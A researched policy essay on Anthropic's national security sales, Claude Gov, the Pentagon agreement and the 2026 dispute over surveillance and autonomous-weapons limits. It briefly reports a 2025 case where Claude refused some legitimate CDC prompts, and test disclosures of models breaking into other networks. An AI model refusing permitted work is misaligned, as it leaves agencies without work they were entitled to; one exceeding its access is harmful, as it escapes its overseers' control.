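# Anthropic's government sales and national security partnerships as a policy strategy

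## What Anthropic has sold to the US government, and on what terms

Anthropic is an American AI company that develops the Claude family of large language models. Seven former OpenAI employees founded it in 2021. It is a public benefit corporation, a legal form that lets its directors weigh safety and social effects alongside profit.

Since 2024 Anthropic has sold Claude to US defence, intelligence and civilian agencies, and it presents this work as part of its safety mission as well as a business. In early 2026 it fell out with one of these customers, the Department of Defense (which the Trump administration also calls the Department of War), because it refused to allow Claude to be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

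Anthropic began preparing for government work in 2023, according to its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), the lawsuit it filed after its break with the government. The company joined a federal consortium on AI safety, made agreements with cloud providers and sought authorisation under FedRAMP, the government's programme for approving the security of cloud services. In 2024 it worked with the Department of Energy to evaluate a model in a Top Secret environment, which Anthropic describes as a first for a leading AI developer.

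### The first sales and the usage-policy exceptions

Agencies could first buy Claude in June 2024. Anthropic announced in *Expanding access to Claude for government* that Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3 Sonnet were available in the Amazon Web Services (AWS) marketplace for the intelligence community and in GovCloud, the part of AWS reserved for government work.

Anthropic's standard rules would have left an intelligence agency few uses for Claude. The *Usage Policy* (2024), in the version effective 6 June of that year, prohibited customers from using Claude to design or produce weapons, to track a person's location or communications without consent, or for facial recognition, battlefield management or predictive policing. It also prohibited using Claude to identify material for a government to censor. Police forces could use it to summarise documents, help with training and accounting, and analyse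 data in the search for missing persons, but not for other official law enforcement purposes.

The same policy lets Anthropic sign contracts with "certain governmental customers" that fit the restrictions to the customer's public mission and legal authorities. It can do so only if, "in Anthropic's judgment", the contract's restrictions and the accompanying safeguards are enough to contain the harms the policy addresses. Anthropic also picks the customers, and the clause provides for no outside review. The clause's wording is unchanged in the current version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy*.

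In June 2024 Anthropic said it had used this clause to let "carefully selected" agencies use its models for legally authorised foreign intelligence analysis. Its examples were combating human trafficking, identifying covert influence or sabotage campaigns, and warning of possible military activity early enough for diplomacy to prevent it. Every other restriction remained, including those on disinformation campaigns, the design or use of weapons, censorship and malicious cyber operations. The exceptions covered only models at AI Safety Level 2, a lower level on the scale Anthropic uses to match safeguards to how dangerous a model could be.

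Anthropic's 2024 exceptions named only intelligence analysis. The defence uses of Claude listed in its 2026 lawsuit went well beyond that. They included support for military operations, and software projects for "offensive and defensive cyber operations". Anthropic also acknowledged that it had worked with the Pentagon on changes to its restrictions. Some of the difference may not reflect a change of terms, since a legally authorised military cyber operation may never have counted as "malicious". The complaint gives only one example from the government addendum to the usage policy, which is again the analysis of lawfully collected foreign intelligence.

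Anthropic also says in the lawsuit that the policy has "always prohibited" mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare without human oversight. The 2024 text doesn't name either one, but covers them through broader bans on weapons, battlefield management and tracking people without consent. The current version is more explicit, barring software for targeting and fire control and prohibiting customers from fitting weapons to autonomous platforms. The two limits that Anthropic later defended against the Pentagon are therefore a small part of what it forbids its ordinary customers.

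Anthropic made no comparable allowance for domestic policing. In 2025, Gizmodo's *Anthropic Wants to Be the One Good AI Company in Trump's America* cited a report that law enforcement agencies felt restricted by the company's usage policy, and that its refusal to permit surveillance tasks was irritating the administration.

### The partnership with Palantir and Amazon

On 7 November 2024 Anthropic and Palantir, a data analytics company that has mainly served government and defence customers, announced a partnership with AWS to bring Claude to intelligence and defence agencies. Anthropic supplies the model, at first from the Claude 3 and 3.5 families. AWS provides the cloud and SageMaker, a managed service for running the model. Palantir builds Claude into the Palantir AI Platform and hosts it in a secure environment. Agency officials work in Palantir's software, where Claude can sort large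 volumes of data, look for patterns and help review documents. The companies stressed that officials keep the authority to make decisions.

The environment had Impact Level 6 accreditation from the Defense Information Systems Agency. This accreditation covers systems that handle classified defence data up to one level below top secret, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic partners with AWS and Palantir to provide AI models* (2024). Few companies have it. Contractors that already know the government's accreditation rules have a head start, according to Axios' *Anthropic, Palantir, Amazon team up on defense AI*. The partnership therefore let Anthropic, a young AI firm, avoid a long wait for accreditation. Amazon was also a major investor in Anthropic.

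With ordinary customers, Anthropic's Safeguards Team monitors use and can throttle, suspend or end access. But the company told a federal appeals court in April 2026 that once Claude is deployed on a classified network, Anthropic has no visibility into use, no technical means of control and no "kill switch", according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). Thiyagu Ramasamy, its head of public sector, had explained why in an earlier sworn declaration. According to AIChief's summary, he said Claude runs on an "air-gapped" system, one cut off from outside networks, which a third-party contractor manages. Anthropic cannot push an update to it without authorisation.

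Anthropic had a motive to describe itself as powerless, because the Pentagon was arguing that the company might disable or alter Claude during an operation. But the statement also works against Anthropic, because if it cannot see how an agency uses Claude, it cannot check whether the agency is following the usage policy. On these networks the policy is a contractual promise, backed only by what the model declines to do. Any records of use would be with the agency and the contractor that runs the system. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* reports, for example, that during the war with Iran, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was asked whether Claude had played a part in an American airstrike that killed 120 schoolchildren, and he answered that he did not know.

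### Claude Gov

Until 2025, the agencies used the same models as everyone else, under altered terms. In June 2025, Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of models built for US national security customers and available only to people who work in classified environments. The judge in the company's later lawsuit found that the Pentagon had been using Claude Gov since March 2025 through the platforms of Anthropic's partners, and that the models could analyse documents marked Top Secret (*Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling* reproduces the text). Top Secret is one level above what Impact Level 6 allows.

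Anthropic listed four improvements: better handling of classified material, better understanding of intelligence and defence documents, stronger skills in languages that matter to national security, and better interpretation of cybersecurity data. It explained the first by saying the models "refuse less when engaging with classified information". Anthropic trains its public models to refuse certain requests, and they cannot tell a cleared analyst from someone holding a leaked file. On a network where everyone has clearance, these refusals only hinder the work.

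In its lawsuit, Anthropic said that Claude Gov is less likely to refuse requests the company would prohibit for civilians, and it named military operations and threat analysis as well as classified documents. An agency therefore gets two separate concessions from the company, a contract that lets its staff ask for more and a model trained to do more of what they ask.

Anthropic stated that Claude Gov "underwent the same rigorous safety testing as all of our Claude models", but published no results with the announcement. It also did not explain how it judges tests that check whether a model complies with dangerous requests, given that it built Claude Gov to comply more often. Its statement would be true even if it ran the same tests but accepted different results for Claude Gov.

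### Lawrence Livermore and the July 2025 contract

There were two large deployments in July 2025. The first was at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a Department of Energy laboratory best known for its work on nuclear weapons. Anthropic announced in *Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory expands Claude for Enterprise* that the whole laboratory, about 10,000 scientists, researchers and other staff, would get Claude for Enterprise, its standard product for large organisations. About 3,200 of them had tried Claude at events in March. The planned uses included fusion research, materials science, biosecurity, and analysis of atmospheric data after a nuclear, chemical or biological release. Anthropic also said the deployment would support work on nuclear deterrence, but did not set out which usage terms applied to that work. It had previously developed a classifier for nuclear risk with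 the department's National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the US nuclear stockpile.

The second was the company's first direct agreement with the Pentagon. On 14 July the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced awards worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI to develop "agentic" workflows, in which a model carries out a series of steps with little supervision. The awards were separate from the general access to language models that the office was already giving staff through military platforms such as the Maven Smart System, Palantir's software for intelligence and targeting.

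Anthropic's award was a two-year "prototype other transaction agreement". The Pentagon uses these agreements to pay for research and prototypes without all the rules of a normal procurement contract, as Calibre Defence's *Defence AI* (2025) explains. Anthropic agreed to find where AI could help most and build working prototypes for those uses, fine-tuned on the Pentagon's data. It also agreed to help defence experts anticipate how adversaries might use AI.

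A ceiling is the most that the Pentagon may spend under such an agreement. The supplier earns money only as the two sides agree on pieces of work and the government funds them, so the total may end up far below the ceiling. HigherGov's *Other Transaction Agreement HQ08832590014* lists the Anthropic prototype at $1,999,998 over two years, about one per cent of the $200 million ceiling. That is probably the sum committed at signing, though the record does not show what Anthropic was eventually paid. When the Pentagon cancelled the agreement in 2026, Anthropic lost the chance to earn up to $200 million, though Newsday (2026) and many others called it a $200 million contract.

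The text of the four agreements was not public until The Intercept sued under the Freedom of Information Act and obtained more than 400 pages of contract documents, many of them heavily redacted. The agreements' stated purpose is to build prototypes that "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making", but much of what the companies agreed to do is closer to consulting than to selling software.

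All four agreements provide for the Pentagon and the companies to share information with each other. The Pentagon may give the companies test datasets for military uses, briefings on operational missions and threats, and its plans for adopting AI. The companies comment on the Pentagon's AI strategy and brief officials on how their models perform, on likely applications and on where the technology is heading. Their engineers and policy experts take part in tabletop exercises, in which participants talk or play through an invented crisis. The Pentagon hoped the exchange would allow "iterative refinement" of the models for intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems.

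The companies also agreed to hold exercises in "risk forecasting" and "threat ideation", in which they would predict what dangers the next generation of models might bring, so that the Pentagon could "avoid strategic surprise". This gave Anthropic a chance to present its safety research to military planners. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, saw a conflict of interest in the arrangement. She told The Intercept that the forecasts AI companies have produced so far offer little evidence and focus on risks that suit the companies, such as an arms race, and that the public needs independent assessments. Her concern about a conflict of interest is reasonable even if Anthropic's forecasts are good, because the agreement has the company advising the Pentagon on the dangers of its own products.

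Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who studies machine learning in war, drew a different conclusion from the same papers. In her view, companies that had agreed to work on "autonomous systems" were in a weak position to proclaim firm limits on autonomous weapons months later. The phrase is broad and covers unarmed drones and programs that patch networks as well as weapons. The released pages do not show which of these Anthropic worked on. Later amendments added deliverables to the agreements, but the government redacted the descriptions of these deliverables, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. Anthropic did not answer The Intercept's questions about its contract. In its lawsuit, it describes the work as still at an early stage, with its staff "scoping out" where Claude could be useful.

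### The $1 offer

Anthropic then expanded its sales to civilian agencies. On 12 August 2025 the General Services Administration, the federal purchasing agency, announced that Anthropic would offer Claude to all three branches of government for $1. The deal was part of OneGov, the programme through which the agency negotiates software prices for the whole government. OpenAI had made a similar offer shortly before.

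Claude was priced at $1 per agency for up to a year, according to the purchasing agency's release (GSA, 2025). Other accounts were less clear. Washington Technology's *GSA and Anthropic ink deal for Claude AI across all government branches* (2025) described Claude as available to federal employees "for a $1 fee", which a reader could take as a price per person. The opening of Anthropic's post, *Offering expanded Claude access across all three branches of the U.S. government* (2025), gave no unit. Anthropic also promised technical help with getting started.

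For the $1 price, an agency received both Claude for Enterprise and Claude for Government. Claude for Government is a separate product from Claude Gov. It meets the FedRAMP High standard for sensitive but unclassified work and is not for use on the classified networks where Claude Gov runs. Executive agencies could order immediately through the GSA's existing supplier schedule, while Congress and the courts had to approve the arrangement first and then buy through their own channels.

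The offer brought in almost no revenue at that price. Ramasamy described it as "removing barriers", and a year of nearly free use would also have given agencies time to build Claude into their work before they had to pay the normal price. Before the year was up, GSA ended the contract during the dispute of early 2026, and with it the offer to all three branches, according to the lawsuit Anthropic filed that March.

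Anthropic can learn more about how customers use Claude when they buy it through a reseller than when they use it on a classified network. Its terms require reseller customers to follow the usage policy and cooperate with reasonable requests for information, including requests to verify how they are using the service.

### The advisory council

On 27 August 2025 Anthropic announced an eleven-member National Security and Public Sector Advisory Council. The list below comes from Intelligence Community News' *Anthropic unveils national security, public sector advisors*, which reproduced the announcement.

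| Member | Background |
|---|---|
| Roy Blunt | Senator for Missouri; member of the Select Committee on Intelligence |
| David S. Cohen | Deputy director of the CIA; Treasury under secretary for terrorism and financial intelligence |
| Richard Fontaine | Foreign policy adviser to Senator John McCain; now head of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank |
| Christopher Fonzone | Head of the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel; general counsel to the Director of National Intelligence |
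| Lisa E. Gordon-Hagerty | Head of the National Nuclear Security Administration in the first Trump administration |
| Josh Hodges | National security adviser to House Speaker Mike Johnson |
| Jill M. Hruby | Head of the National Nuclear Security Administration under Biden; director of Sandia National Laboratories |
| Mike Kuiken | National security adviser to Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer |
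| Dave Luber | Director of cybersecurity at the National Security Agency; executive director of US Cyber Command |
| Patrick M. Shanahan | Acting secretary of defense in the first Trump administration |
| Jon Tester | Senator for Montana; chairman of the Appropriations Subcommittee on Defense |

Anthropic asked the council to help it find and develop "high-impact applications" in cybersecurity, intelligence analysis and scientific research, deepen its partnerships with government, and support industry standards for responsible national security work. Most of that is business development. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic forms new security council to help secure AI's place in government* interpreted the council as a way to secure a place in a lucrative market. The membership is consistent with that interpretation, since it includes people from both parties and Tester's old subcommittee oversaw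 some $800 billion in defence and intelligence spending. Some members also have current ties to the industry, including Shanahan, who sits on the board of Leidos, a defence contractor.

The council advises Anthropic, which announced no vote, veto or right of inspection for it. Formal power over the company lies elsewhere, partly with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which selects members of Anthropic's board of directors. Fontaine belongs to both, but he has a say in who governs the company only as a trustee.

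That autumn Anthropic began negotiating a further agreement, which would put Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace its usage policy with permission for "all lawful uses", and the talks failed over that demand in 2026.

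## Whether a safety-minded company should supply the military

Amodei gave his fullest defence of Anthropic's national security work in *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, shortly before the break with the Pentagon. He predicts AI systems that together amount to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Autocrats today need people to carry out their orders, and those people sometimes refuse. He worries that a government could instead use AI, which would not refuse, to read everyone's messages or steer a swarm of armed drones. He also worries that a state with such systems could overpower states without them.

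Amodei argues that nuclear weapons might not deter an attack by a country with powerful AI, because the AI might find ways to locate submarines or disable the satellites that detect launches. He thinks other defences would need AI comparable to the attacker's, and that a country that gets ahead may stay ahead because each generation of AI can help build the next. He concludes that democracies must have the lead, and gives this as the reason Anthropic supplies the defence and intelligence agencies of the US and its allies.

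A lead in AI research does little for a country whose agencies don't use the technology, so Anthropic argues on its *Policy* page that democracies must also outpace authoritarian countries in adopting AI. It lists Claude Gov and its other government products as part of that effort. This step connects the theory to the sales, but it is also the weakest, because Amodei's argument concerns systems far more powerful than the Claude 3 models that agencies first bought in 2024. His argument justifies those early sales at most as a way for agencies to start practising.

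Amodei acknowledges that democratic governments could turn AI against their own citizens. He compares these governments to an immune system, which protects the body but can also attack it, and notes that the safeguards against such abuse are already eroding in some democracies. He argues that democracies should use AI for national defence in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries. Someone who trusts the US government less than he does could accept nearly all of his premises and still oppose the sales.

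### Influence, export controls and revenue

Anthropic also says its work can affect how the state uses AI. In its June 2024 announcement, it called working with governments "essential" to a safe transition to more powerful AI. When it won the Pentagon agreement a year later, it said the two sides would exchange technical insights and operational feedback to speed up "responsible AI adoption". But Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, wrote that operational decisions belong to the military and that Anthropic's concerns were about broad areas of use.

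A related argument is that officials who use advanced models will govern them better. Observers have mostly inferred this argument from Anthropic's conduct. Its 2024 announcement described the sales alongside its work with government testers, but did not say that the sales would help that work. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, came closer to making the argument when he defended the Palantir partnership in *evhub's Shortform* on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write. He argued that anyone who takes catastrophic risks seriously has to engage with the US government, and that trying to keep it from using AI is not a viable strategy. He had shown the post to Anthropic before publishing it, but said the views were his own. But an official who summarises reports with Claude learns little about catastrophic risk. The exercises and briefings in the Pentagon agreement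 are a more plausible way to teach officials about it.

Military supply is similarly linked to export controls, as part of the same policy. Anthropic wants the US to stop China from buying advanced chips and the machines that make them. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei called for a coalition of democracies that would share this equipment among themselves, deny it to adversaries, and produce AI-powered drones and cyberdefences for its members. Observers also infer that supplying the military makes policymakers more willing to listen to Anthropic on export controls and safety rules. Anthropic has not said so, though it has used its defence work as a credential. Amodei opened his 2026 *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* with the company's record on classified networks and its support for chip controls, before explaining why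 he would not give up the two limits.

In the same statement, he said Anthropic had given up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. That is more than the Pentagon agreement's $200 million ceiling, and it is evidence that the company is sincere in what it says about China. The evidence isn't conclusive, because chip controls also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors.

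Anthropic also has a commercial motive, which observers such as Tom's Hardware have emphasised more than the company has. But Anthropic openly uses safety as a selling point. It said in July 2025 that its testing and "strict usage policies" made Claude "uniquely suited" to sensitive national security work. Safety helps sales in this way until a customer wants something the policy forbids. Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported that in October 2025 Anthropic was planning to widen the uses it permitted. An unnamed source said that more capable and reliable models had made this safe, and that it could also increase government adoption.

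### Whether the models are reliable enough

Khlaaf argues that the public dispute over companies' "red lines" distracts from the more basic problem that generative AI makes things up. She says that such models are often only about 50 per cent accurate and should not help choose targets, even if a person makes the final decision. In an interview with Democracy Now!, she gave an example from Gaza, citing an Associated Press investigation. The Israeli military used language models to translate intercepted Arabic, and a model took a word like "payment" to mean "payload", which put people on a target list. The example does not involve Claude, but Anthropic built Claude Gov for tasks that include translation and document analysis.

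Amodei agrees in part, saying that today's models are "simply not reliable enough" for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with no person involved. For everything else, Anthropic relies on people to check the output. In *Generative AI is learning to spy for the US military*, Khlaaf says that a human in the loop is "not always a meaningful mitigation" because there is little reason to think people will catch every mistake. The Gaza example supports her, since an analyst who can't read Arabic has no way to notice a bad translation. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) adds that software that turns a complicated situation into scores and thresholds can steer a commander towards its recommendation even when the commander is formally free to reject it.

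Her general accuracy figure is weaker evidence, because accuracy depends on the task and the model, and models have improved quickly. People also mistranslate and overlook things, so the useful comparison is between analysts with and without Claude, working on the same material. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) uses language models as agents in a simulated conflict over several turns and measures how often they target civilian or dual-use sites. Because the models choose the targets themselves, the test doesn't measure how a model's advice changes an officer's choice, which is what matters for the uses Anthropic permits.

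Some researchers share Khlaaf's concern but not her conclusion. In *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, Probasco, Burtell and colleagues find it unsurprising that commanders want AI to support their decisions, and ask what deploying it responsibly would require. Under that approach, unreliability is a reason to restrict and test the models, and a reason to refuse the work only if no one tests them.

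### Who tests them

Khlaaf thinks no one did enough testing. After the July 2025 awards, she told DefenseScoop that military testing and risk assessment normally take much longer than the Pentagon took to arrange the four agreements. The department had also recently halved the office that oversees its operational testing. Based on published evaluations, she judged that none of the four companies' models would likely meet the usual standard for systems that support critical military work.

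The best reply is that the agreements were for prototypes, and Khlaaf accepts that experiments and research projects may not need full testing. She answers that the Pentagon, in its announcement, spoke of using the models for "critical national security challenges". The reply is reasonably convincing for the July agreement, under which Anthropic's staff were still looking for useful applications months later, but not for Claude Gov, which was already handling classified documents.

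Khlaaf also objects to companies judging the risks of their own products. She told The Intercept that it is a "subversion of democratic processes" when they decide what counts as an acceptable risk in matters of life and death. She questioned their competence as well, citing disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic that their models had broken into other companies' networks during tests.

Anthropic agrees with Khlaaf in principle that AI companies should not be the only ones to decide whether their systems are safe, and it submits models to government institutes in the US and Britain before release. In June 2026 Amodei went further and proposed compulsory testing by outside evaluators and a government power to block a model's release. But his proposal covers only the catastrophic risks that Anthropic worries about most: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated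 AI research that could make the other three worse. A model could pass all four tests and still make the ordinary errors that Khlaaf worries about, such as mistranslating an intercepted phone call.

Khlaaf's objection also counts against Anthropic's hope of influencing the military. She cited xAI's model Grok, which praised Hitler after the company changed its instructions. She concluded that an AI company can always nudge its model towards a particular view, and that this gives companies "far too much control over our military systems". Anthropic counts a careful supplier's influence as a benefit of the sales, but Khlaaf considers it one more thing that somebody independent has to check.

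### Whether Anthropic's limits are firm

Goodfriend questions the companies' consistency, since they announced their limits only after signing the contracts. She told The Intercept that the contracts show engineers working "in lockstep" with the Pentagon on systems for surveillance, targeting and killing, and that this casts some doubt on the limits the companies say they put on military use.

Amodei replies that mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons were never part of Anthropic's contracts with the Pentagon. That would answer the charge that the company invented its limits in 2026, though the redactions make his claim hard to check. He also denies that Anthropic opposes autonomous weapons in principle. He calls partially autonomous weapons "vital" to the defence of democracy and says fully autonomous ones may prove critical too. He had offered to help the Pentagon make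 fully autonomous weapons more reliable.

So working on autonomous systems does not contradict refusing to supply fully autonomous weapons today. But this answer makes the refusal temporary, because it depends on how reliable the models are and whether proper oversight exists, and Anthropic would be one of the judges of both. The limit on surveillance is different because Amodei calls mass domestic surveillance incompatible with democratic values, and a more accurate model would make it worse. Goodfriend's doubts therefore apply more strongly to the limit on weapons than to the limit on surveillance.

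Anthropic has also loosened its rules before. In October 2025, Axios reported changes that would have let the Pentagon use Claude Gov for cyber operations with a person involved. Claude Gov had previously only analysed cyber threats. A company may reasonably change its rules as its models improve, but each change makes it harder for outsiders to know which remaining rules are permanent.

### Objections from the AI safety community

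People who share Hubinger's concern about catastrophic risk disagreed widely in their replies to his post on the Palantir deal. One commenter, a self-described "common critic" of Anthropic, thought that defence work was basically fine and that very little of the danger from AI comes through military technology or intelligence analysis. This critic worried more that such work might impair Anthropic's judgement and make the company harder for the government and public to hold to account.

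Another commenter thought that the work would increase the risk somewhat. This person saw about a 15 per cent chance that current methods could be enough to make powerful AI safe. The commenter reasoned that if they are enough, it will be because training shapes how a model behaves, which would make it a bad idea to train a model for lethal purposes. The objection seems to have little bearing on the foreign intelligence analysis that Anthropic permitted in 2024, but it has become stronger because the company has since agreed to support military operations and to fine-tune prototypes on Pentagon data.

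Stephen Fowler called Hubinger's reasoning "overly convenient" because it reached the one conclusion that did not threaten Hubinger's job. He asked what future event would make Hubinger call the partnership a mistake, such as an American ally murdering union activists with the help of a list that Claude compiled from social media and phone data. Hubinger did not answer in the exchange that followed. The question also applies to Anthropic, which promised in 2024 to evaluate its partnerships and their effects regularly but did not say what result would lead it to end one.

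The charge that Anthropic feeds an arms race predates the Palantir deal and extends beyond it. Elsewhere on the same page, one critic writes that the company has "substantially accelerated" the race, and another that its contribution to safety probably doesn't make up for this. A third argues that several AI companies, including Anthropic, began largely because their founders feared that someone worse would build powerful AI first, and that everyone hurries if everyone acts on that fear. J Bostock, another commenter, complained that an earlier essay by Amodei argued for the US to seek global hegemony through AI. Military sales could add to the race by bringing in money and by encouraging governments to treat AI as a weapon they must get before their rivals do.

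Amodei replies that the race exists anyway, and that export controls slow the other side down. Chip controls may well give the US more time, but they do nothing about the race between American companies, and defence contracts give those companies one more thing to compete for. The money is probably a minor factor, given how little the Pentagon appears to have committed to Anthropic at the start. The contracts could have a larger effect on how governments think about AI, but that is much harder to measure.

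Critics also say that Anthropic exploits its reputation for caution. One commenter in the thread advised people not to read usage policies as commitments, and expected the company to allow weapons development if it became profitable enough. In 2026 Anthropic lost its Pentagon business rather than give up the two limits, which is evidence against the crudest version of this criticism. That refusal improved its reputation further. A commenter on Wiblin (2026), which defends Anthropic's position, warned that people in the effective altruism movement were becoming uncritical supporters of the company simply because it was standing up to the Pentagon.

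### If others would supply the models anyway

Supporters of the sales often say that if Anthropic refused, a less careful company would take its place. In *The Pentagon Threatens Anthropic*, Astral Codex Ten blogger Scott Alexander calls Anthropic the most safety-conscious AI company, which would make it a better supplier than most.

In the LessWrong thread, Tao Lin disputed the premise. Lin argued that bureaucracy blocks many military projects, and that an exclusive deal with an old-fashioned contractor could delay military AI by two years or more. Someone else replied that the National Security Agency would build its own models. Another commenter thought that might be better, since the agency would not sell to Saudi Arabia and could stop its knowledge from spreading to private companies.

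Later events favour the supporters. The Pentagon made awards to four companies in July 2025, and when Anthropic refused its terms in 2026, the other three soon agreed to put their models on classified networks. By then, one company's refusal could not keep the military from having language models. The case was less clear in 2024, when Amodei says Anthropic became the first leading AI company to put its models on those networks. Its entry may have led the military to use language models sooner and made it easier for the other companies to follow.

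The argument also creates a problem for Anthropic. If a rival can easily replace Claude, Anthropic's sales add little to the defence of democracy, which is its main reason for making them. If Claude is hard to replace, the company can't say that refusing to sell would change nothing. Amodei leaned towards the view that Claude is hard to replace in March 2026, when he offered to keep supplying the models at nominal cost so that troops would not lose important tools during combat. The two claims are easiest to reconcile if Claude is somewhat better than its rivals and Anthropic's terms are somewhat stricter. In that case, the value of having Anthropic as the supplier depends on whether it can influence its customer and whether its terms hold.

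### Influence and enforcement

Anthropic and its critics disagree about whether a company gains influence over the government by working inside it. Anthropic's *Policy* page credits its national security relationships with helping it quickly disrupt an AI-run cyber espionage campaign in late 2025. That shows useful cooperation against an outside attacker, but not that Anthropic changed what the government itself does with AI. The advice that the companies agreed to give the Pentagon does not settle the matter either. Better evidence would be a decision that officials made differently because of what Anthropic told them. The government can also influence the company, as the "common critic" feared. The widening of Anthropic's permitted uses would be expected if that had happened, but also if the models had simply improved.

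They also disagree about whether limits hold once a model is on a classified network. Amodei wrote in February 2026 that, to Anthropic's knowledge, its two limits had not been a barrier to the military's use of Claude. But Anthropic cannot see what happens on those networks, so his statement would be true whether agencies had never wanted the forbidden uses or had gone ahead with them without telling anyone. A commenter in the LessWrong thread cited Edward Snowden's disclosures that U.S. agencies had spied on Americans despite laws against it, and proposed that a few Anthropic employees review how agencies use the models.

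## Whether the supplier or the state sets the limits on use

When the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing GenAI.mil in autumn 2025, the Pentagon told the company to drop all its restrictions on how the military could use Claude. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the fullest account of what followed. In it, Judge Rita Lin quotes emails that Amodei exchanged with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, between December 2025 and March 2026.

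Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two. Its terms for the Pentagon prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare". Amodei has publicly called these uses mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. His wording is more precise about weapons, since Anthropic accepts partly autonomous ones.

The Pentagon's demand for "all lawful purposes" also had several versions, each of which would make the law the only limit on use. During the talks, the Pentagon asked for itself, its contractors and its subcontractors to be able to use Claude "for all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services, which made the negotiating position a policy for all suppliers. After the break, he demanded "full, unrestricted access to Anthropic's models for every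 LAWFUL purpose".

### How the talks failed

The emails were polite, and the two men traded drafts of contract language. On 15 January, Amodei explained his proposed limits in detail and said they came from Anthropic's knowledge of how its models behave and fail, "not second-guessing" the Pentagon's expertise in operations. Michael asked Anthropic to trust the Pentagon and its "principle of all lawful use cases". Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it preferred one.

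They later disagreed about what Anthropic had proposed at a meeting on 4 December. According to Michael, the company's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. He described this as a demand for "an approval role in the operational decision chain", while Lin described it as an offer to allow exceptions. Both descriptions are fair. An exception would have made the limit more flexible, but an officer might have had to phone Anthropic during an operation to get one.

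The dispute was also becoming public. Amodei published his January essay and gave the New York Times an interview on 12 February. News reports quoted Hegseth as saying the Pentagon would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never have a veto over the Pentagon. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and every other agency. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what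 it needs, to get Claude without the restrictions. The threats are hard to reconcile, because one treats Claude as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it.

Amodei publicly refused on 26 February, saying Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access that Hegseth wanted. But he also wrote that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation.

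### The Pentagon's case

Hegseth wrote that the president and the American people would decide the future of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". Voters can replace a president and Congress can change the law, but neither has any say over Anthropic's usage policy. The Pentagon was also not asking to break the law, and the statutes on surveillance and the rules of war would still have applied. A contractual ban on "mass" surveillance, however, requires someone to decide how much surveillance counts as mass. If the two sides disagreed about that during a crisis, a private company could dispute an order that the government's own lawyers had approved.

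The Pentagon also worried that a constrained model might fail when troops needed it. Its lawyers cited a 2025 incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), where the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem, and Lin's August ruling mentions no sign of bad intent. The incident does show that a cautious model can unintentionally obstruct legitimate government work, and a unit in combat can't wait for a fix. But accepting "all lawful purposes" would not have solved this, because refusals come from how Anthropic trains a model, and the two limits were only contract terms.

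Finally, the Pentagon said it no longer trusted Anthropic. Michael reported that an Anthropic executive had questioned a software vendor about Claude's use in a military operation. Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic did not object to that use. Sharon Swingle, a government lawyer, later told an appeals court there was a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). A customer that depends on a supplier has reason to worry about new restrictions, though Anthropic had been removing restrictions in these talks.

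### Anthropic's case

Anthropic objected to autonomous weapons on grounds of reliability, and Amodei told Michael that the objection rested on the company's own training and testing of Claude. On this view, the limit is more like a manufacturer's safety warning than an opinion about how to fight wars, since Anthropic knows less than the Pentagon about war but more about how Claude fails.

On surveillance, Amodei argued that AI changes what the government can do "in ways that existing law was not written to address". An agency may be allowed to hold more data about Americans than its staff can read. A model can read all of it, so a promise to obey the law protects people less than it did when the law was written. Anthropic also feared that Claude might collect "more information about U.S. persons than the user intended". Anthropic can agree that Congress should fix an outdated law and still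 decline to supply the tool until it does.

Anthropic also argued that, like any other seller, it could decline terms. It told the court that dropping the two limits "would erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". Nobody in the litigation disputed that the Pentagon could buy from someone else instead. If the Pentagon had done only that, neither side would have imposed its limits on the other.

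### The ban and the two designations

On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave the Pentagon and others that relied on it six months to phase it out. He called the company "radical left" and threatened it with civil and criminal consequences if it did not help with the transition. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was directing the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic".

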